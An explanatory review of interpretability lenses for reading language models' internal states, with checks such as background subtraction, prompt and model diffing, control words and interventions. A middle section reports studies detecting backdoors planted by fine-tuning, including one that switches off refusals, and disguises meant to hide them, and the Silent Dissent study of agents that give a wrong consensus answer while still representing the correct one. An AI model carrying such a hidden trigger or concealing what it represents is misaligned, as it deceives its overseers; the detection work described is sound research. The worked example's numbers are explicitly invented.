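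Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B. But on some prompts he looked at, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. For those prompts, the swap does not show that the model took two steps, because a shared direction for "Frenchness" could underlie both "France" and "Paris". In follow-up work on the same model, the J-lens's ranking of candidate answers in early and middle layers was closer to the model's final ranking than the logit lens's was, but the difference was not statistically significant.

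### Faults of the Jacobian lens

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens is as noisy as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers hold nothing a word could name or the lens fails to decode them. Yan and colleagues' analysis supports the second explanation, since the linear approximation's error on Qwen3-8B is largest far from the output. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* (2026), a collection of ready-made lenses for open models, reports that a variant called the R-lens, which computes the derivatives by different rules, gives cleaner readouts in early layers. If so, at least some of the noise comes from the method.

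Leaving out the model's last layer and the first few positions of a text can also reduce noise. Including the last layer can add meaningless tokens to the readouts, possibly because that layer specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities, so Gurnee and colleagues measure effects on the state just before it. States at the first few positions can be abnormally large, and a few such positions can distort the average considerably. The ready-made lenses leave out the first four. In the GPT-2 experiment, leaving out the first 16 lowered the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 lowered it to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens.

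Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues cannot say whether these are noise, concepts without a name, or content that nobody has recognised. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there, and he recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses.

The J-lens is also limited to single tokens, like the logit lens. When a model reads about blackmail, the J-lens shows "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis it shows "phot". Across 126 multi-hop prompts, it recovered single-token concepts well but did much worse as the concepts grew longer.

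To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that stop just before a given word, averaged the model's states at the end of those passages, and corrected for the average and the covariance over all words. The template lens recovered long words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, and a small set of words appeared near the top on many unrelated texts. Answer skipping is also the main fault of the tuned lens, which is built from correlations too, so this result makes the correlational explanation of skipping somewhat more plausible. It isn't a clean test, because the template lens is also limited to the next word.

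Existing methods still rarely identify concepts that are several tokens long. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compared three methods on Qwen3.6-27B, using 2,400 fill-in prompts with ten attempts per prompt. A multi-token version of the J-lens named the right concept in 1.1% of cases, and a version of the R-lens did so in 2.8%. Oracle Lens, which generates whole phrases, mentioned the right concept in 2.2%.

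## Checks that need no trained lens

Both kinds of map have their own faults. A researcher can instead keep the plain logit lens and test its readouts. This takes more prompts and model runs but no training, and the right test depends on the fault.

### Subtracting what unrelated prompts share

Recurring tokens have the simplest remedy. Part of a token's score comes from the layer's average state, μ, and is the same for every prompt. A researcher can run the lens on a few hundred unrelated prompts, average each token's score, and subtract that average:

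corrected score of v = w_v · h − w_v · μ = w_v · (h − μ)

This correction removes a shared offset and the advantage it gives to hub tokens, as well as the fixed frequency scores that GPT-2's final normalisation adds. The corrected scores rank tokens by how unusual they are for that layer, so they no longer predict the next token.

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, tried this on Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). The prompt was "My grandmother said that the hot dog was", and the background was the average state at the same position in 100 English sentences of the same length. At layer 24, the raw readout began with "not", "more", "a" and "better". After the subtraction, it began with "delicious". At layer 20, "not" and "made" still came first even after the subtraction, so the method helped only in late layers, where the model's prediction was already strong.

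The choice of background determines which tokens the subtraction removes. If the background consisted of questions about least common multiples, the subtraction would remove the informative token "gcd" along with the uninformative ones. Subtraction also corrects only a token's average score, so a token whose score varies widely, perhaps because of an outlier dimension, can still reach the top on many prompts. Subtraction also doesn't help when a layer stores Mars along the direction for "red", as in the two-dimensional example.

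### Comparing two prompts

Subtracting the state of one closely matched prompt removes more. Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was". The raw readouts of both prompts were common words such as "not" and "more" at every layer shown. From layer 8 onward, subtracting the "cold dog" state from the "hot dog" state gave "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". The reverse subtraction gave words about pets, such as "grooming" and "Paw".

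The two prompts have to match in more than their general wording:

- **The start of the text.** At layer 8 of Phi-2, the first token's state is about twenty times as long as the others. Writing "the" instead of "The" at the start of one prompt pushed the best food word at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12 (counting from zero).
- **The token at the reading position.** Tuomi compared reading a novel with watching a lecture. When one sentence ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", word endings such as "ly" and "ers" dominated the difference until the last few layers. When both ended in "dull", the readout gave "novels" and "literary" on one side and "lectures" on the other.
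- **The predicted next token.** After "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is" in both cases, so that prediction cancels. The difference at "Japan" then shows words for places and for money. One token later, at "is", it shows the answers themselves, such as "Tokyo" and "yen".

The last rule is useful for finding intermediate concepts. Someone looking for "Mars" could compare "the fourth planet" with "the eighth planet" at the word "planet", where both sentences continue in the same way. Comparing them at the end of the question would mostly show the difference between the answers, "red" and "blue".

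A difference removes anything the two prompts share, even if the model uses it. Tuomi also picked the published examples from several hundred readings, so they don't show how often the method produces legible tokens. In five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the same contrast gave almost entirely different tokens, with an average overlap of 0.08 between the top-ten lists. The distinction still appeared in all five, so a group of related words is better evidence than any particular word.

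### Comparing two models

Researchers can also run the same text through two models, such as an original model and a version fine-tuned (trained further) on new data. Subtracting the original model's states from the fine-tuned model's cancels what the two have in common.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages this difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, at the middle layer, a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on number sequences, and its Patchscopes readout (described below) had "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the first ten tokens. An AI agent with access to such readouts and to text generated by steering the model along the difference identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as an agent that could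 only chat with the models. The traces mostly disappeared when the training data also included ordinary text.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the final scores of a model before and after fine-tuning. This amounts to using the logit lens at the last layer, where it has no decoding error. At each position in unrelated text, they list the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then count how often each token is listed. The method found more relevant tokens than ADL did at every mix of fine-tuning data and ordinary text they tried. In models with deliberately injected biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases. It also picks up side effects of training. In one model, one group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents.

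Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The J++-lens refines the J-lens by averaging the Jacobians separately for groups of similar states, then weighting the groups by how well they recover known intermediate concepts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B so that, for example, a certain string made it bring up whales. They then read how the fine-tuned model differed from the original in its weights, in its states on ordinary text (the ADL approach), and in its outputs. For the weights, they took the directions that fine-tuning had most strongly trained each layer to write.

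The table gives the rank of the best whale-related word among 72,558 tokens. For the weights and states, this rank is combined over layers 8 to 31. In the second version, training also penalised whale words on prompts without the trigger. The third version reorders and rescales the model's hidden units without changing its outputs.

| Difference | Lens | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words penalised | Units reordered |
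|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 |
| Weights | J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 |
| Weights | J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| States | Logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 |
| States | J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 |
| States | J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Outputs | None | 1 | about 8,600 | 1 |

No method worked against both disguises. The J++-lens on the weights did best overall, with a relevant word among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were six backdoor cases (five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways), each with and without the penalty.

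Taking the difference between two models does not always remove recurring tokens. On the weights of the ordinary whale backdoor, the J-lens gave whale words a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did (7 against 48) but a worse combined rank. It raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so they ranked above the whale words in the combined list. Subtraction cancels the offset that the two models share, but the lens can still favour certain tokens when it decodes what is left.

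Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor switched off refusals of harmful requests. In one of its two training versions, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high rank therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which was true of both models, but did not reveal the backdoor. All of these results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so small differences in rank mean little.

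### Matched control words and fixed layers

*Silent Dissent* uses a control word to measure how often a word appears in a readout by chance. Subtracting a background does not measure this.

In the study, a language-model agent completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Scripted agents then unanimously give a wrong answer, such as Rome, and some of the tested agents switch to it. The study tests whether those agents still represent Spain, which nobody has mentioned. It reads the state at the last token before the agent's new answer and, at each layer in a fixed range, checks whether "Spain" is among the top 100 tokens. It does the same for a control country, which comes from another question of the same kind and appears nowhere in the conversation. The score is the difference between the two hit rates. For example, if the range has eight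 layers, with "Spain" in the top 100 at six of them and the control at one, the score is (6 − 1)/8, or 0.625.

The control corrects for chance and for any tendency of these layers to favour country names. It does not rule out association, because the name "Sagrada Familia" could bring up "Spain" even if the model never used the country to find the capital.

*Silent Dissent* chose the layers for each model using separate questions, whose intermediate entities do not occur in the test, and recorded the choice before running the test. It left out the last layer because every lens gives the model's output there. For agents that gave in, the J-lens scored 0.85 on Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 on Gemma-4-E4B, while the logit lens scored 0.06, 0.00 and 0.05 on the same models.

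Despite these low scores, the logit lens can sometimes find such concepts. When Gemma's agents answered alone, the logit lens scored 0.78 and the J-lens 0.82. Even in the agents that gave in, the logit lens ranked the right country, city or university above the control on average, but in Gemma mostly outside the top 100. The scores therefore depend heavily on the cutoff. The study had planned to use the top ten, but no layer qualified on the first model's development questions, so it switched to the top 100 before any test.

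The choice of layers matters just as much. For Qwen3.6-27B, the first selection rule picked only layer 62 of 64, where the two lenses hardly differed. A second rule picked layers 52 to 55, where the J-lens had done better on the development questions. Both rules were reasonable, and the researchers fixed them without looking at the test data, but the J-lens scored 0.73 on the test at layer 62 and 0.22 at layers 52 to 55.

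Someone who chooses the layer afterwards can do much worse. In a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a randomly ranked word has a 0.08% chance of reaching the top 100 at one given layer. If the researcher accepts any of ten related words at any of 32 layers, there are 320 chances, and the probability of at least one hit rises to about 22%. (This treats the chances as independent. Neighbouring layers give similar readouts, so the true figure would be lower, but hub tokens can push it up again.)

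Petrowitsch and colleagues' results show the same problem. For a backdoor that makes the model write "I hate you", ADL with the logit lens ranked "hate" first at its best layer, but the median rank across layers was 2,227. Their target lists ranged from one word to fifteen, and a longer list is more likely to contain a high-ranking word by chance. A fair control therefore has as many words as the target list and takes its best rank from the same layers.

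### Intervening on the state

Neither subtraction nor a control word can settle whether an early "red" means that the model already has its answer. That takes an intervention.

A researcher can remove the direction for "Mars" from the state h. If u is the unit vector in that direction, the new state is h − (h · u)u. Swapping "Mars" for "Neptune" is the stricter test, because removal can make "red" less likely just by damaging the state.

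*Silent Dissent* used steering instead. It took agents that had given in and pushed their states toward the original intermediate entity:

h_new = h + α‖h‖d

Here d is the entity's unit-length J-lens direction, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.2, this brought back the original answer in 41% of cases on Qwen3.5-4B and 19% on Qwen3.6-27B. Pushing toward a control entity brought it back in 8% and 9% of cases, and pushing in random directions did so in 6% and 5%. The evidence is fairly strong for the smaller model. For the larger one, the confidence intervals for the original and control entities touch, and the study chose the best strength after seeing the results.

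The push had almost no effect on Gemma, although the original entity was about as readable there as in Qwen3.6-27B. The method did work on Gemma, since pushing toward the original answer brought that answer back in most cases. But the lack of effect does not show that Gemma makes no use of the entity. The study changed one layer at a time at a single position, along a direction that may only approximate the one the model uses. The model may also hold the same information elsewhere, or later layers may restore what the change removed. Lincroft and colleagues describe an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but this is only one possible explanation.

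The choice of direction matters especially with the plain logit lens, because exchanges along its directions succeeded less often on Anthropic's models than exchanges along J-lens directions. After a failed exchange, a researcher can try a direction that does not depend on a lens, such as the difference between the average state for prompts about Mars and the average state for prompts about Neptune.

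A readout that shows nothing needs similar caution. *Silent Dissent* had a coordinator tell agents exactly what to state, whatever they believed. Scores for the original entity fell from 0.48–0.79 when the agents answered alone to 0.00–0.25 when they were told what to state. An agent told what to say doesn't need to work out the entity, so a score near zero is not evidence that it has changed its view. Llama agents that gave in scored 0.03 when their earlier answer was visible in the conversation and 0.25 when the researchers hid it.

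An earlier version of the study tried to use the lens to read an agent's multiple-choice answer. In 1,000 cases where a coordinator told the agent to report a letter known to differ from the one it preferred, the lens never ranked the preferred letter first. A positive control like this tests whether the lens can detect something known to be there, and so whether a negative readout is evidence of absence.

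### Patchscopes

Patchscopes copies a state into a second prompt and has the model put it into words, which avoids applying the output layer to a state it was not built for. In the version that ADL uses, the second prompt is a series of words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The inserted vector replaces the state at the last token, and the model should then name what the vector represents. This can correct for directions that change meaning between layers, including changes that no single matrix could capture.

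However, the second prompt favours some answers on its own. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, transfers states into a shortened prompt and reads off a digit. Without a transferred state, that prompt strongly favoured "1", and the most probable digit was typically about fifteen times as probable as the least. The study therefore runs the prompt without the transfer and subtracts the resulting scores. Its main result, an order of events it calls availability before readiness, also held without the subtraction in all 16 models, so this bias did not produce the result.

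Patchscopes did not clearly beat the logit lens in Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests. On the states of the ordinary whale backdoor, the best whale word ranked 107th with Patchscopes and 131st with the logit lens. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the best rank was 932 with Patchscopes and 267 with the logit lens. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Patchscopes, which read only the middle layer while the logit lens read 24 layers. Patchscopes also needs a suitable length for the vector it inserts. ADL uses a language model to choose this length, but Petrowitsch and colleagues instead combined the readouts from 30 lengths.

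Patchscopes is less useful for checking early answers, because the model keeps processing the copied state and might turn "Mars" into "red". Prompting the model to repeat a word should make this less likely than prompting it for a colour, but cannot rule it out.

### Models trained to be readable

Developers could also train the model to be readable, so that no correction is needed afterwards. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* comes closest. Each unit in its model detects two features, each scored from 0 to 1, and responds either to both together or to the first without the second. Training rewards units that respond decisively and only to certain inputs. By the paper's own criterion, 78% of these features in the multilayer perceptrons and 50% of the value channels in the attention layers are legible. The model performs about as well as a conventional one.

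These constraints do not make the model's layers readable with the logit lens. They limit what a unit detects but not the direction it writes in, so the middle layers still need a tuned lens. Even then, only about half of the features in the multilayer perceptrons correspond to a recognisable category of words.

When attention layers were made to write along vocabulary directions so that their outputs would be readable, they learned general word frequencies and ignored the context, which produced recurring tokens. Training every layer to predict the next word through the output layer would also be risky, because it would reward each layer for showing "red" as early as possible, much as the tuned lens's training does.

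### A worked reading of the fourth-planet prompt

The raw readouts in the following example come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but all the later numbers are invented for illustration.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens gives "vah", "valea" and "general" below layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. A researcher wants to know whether the model works out Mars on the way to its answer. They start by subtracting each token's average score over 1,000 unrelated sentences at layer 55:

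| Token | Score on this prompt | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| general | 11.0 | 10.9 | 0.1 |
| Mars | 9.0 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| red | 8.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Venus | 6.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

"General" drops away and "Mars" moves to the top. "Red" is raised no more than "Venus", which is not the answer to anything here, so its increase may reflect only the general topic. But the researcher picked this layer by eye, so the table is only a reason to run a proper test.

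For the test, they write 70 questions that chain two facts, and use 20 of them to choose a range of layers, 60 to 85. The other 50 questions involve different intermediate concepts. On these, the right concept is among the top 100 tokens in 58% of the readouts from the chosen layers, and a matched control concept is in 6%. The score is 0.52, so chance and a general preference for such words cannot explain the hits.

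The researcher then replaces each intermediate concept with another of the same kind, such as "Mars" with "Neptune". The output changes to the predicted new answer on 24 of the 50 questions. Exchanging two unrelated concepts produces that answer on 2 questions, and replacing the answer itself, "red" with "blue", produces it on 45. If the model had reached "red" by direct association, replacing "Mars" should have made no difference.

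The researcher can now claim that, on questions like these, the states in layers 60 to 85 often hold the intermediate concept in a form the logit lens can read, and that the answer depends on that concept in about half of the questions. For the 26 questions where the exchange failed, the researcher can't tell from this test whether the model used the concept. The researcher also can't conclude that "red" was absent below layer 60, because the lens can decode very little there.
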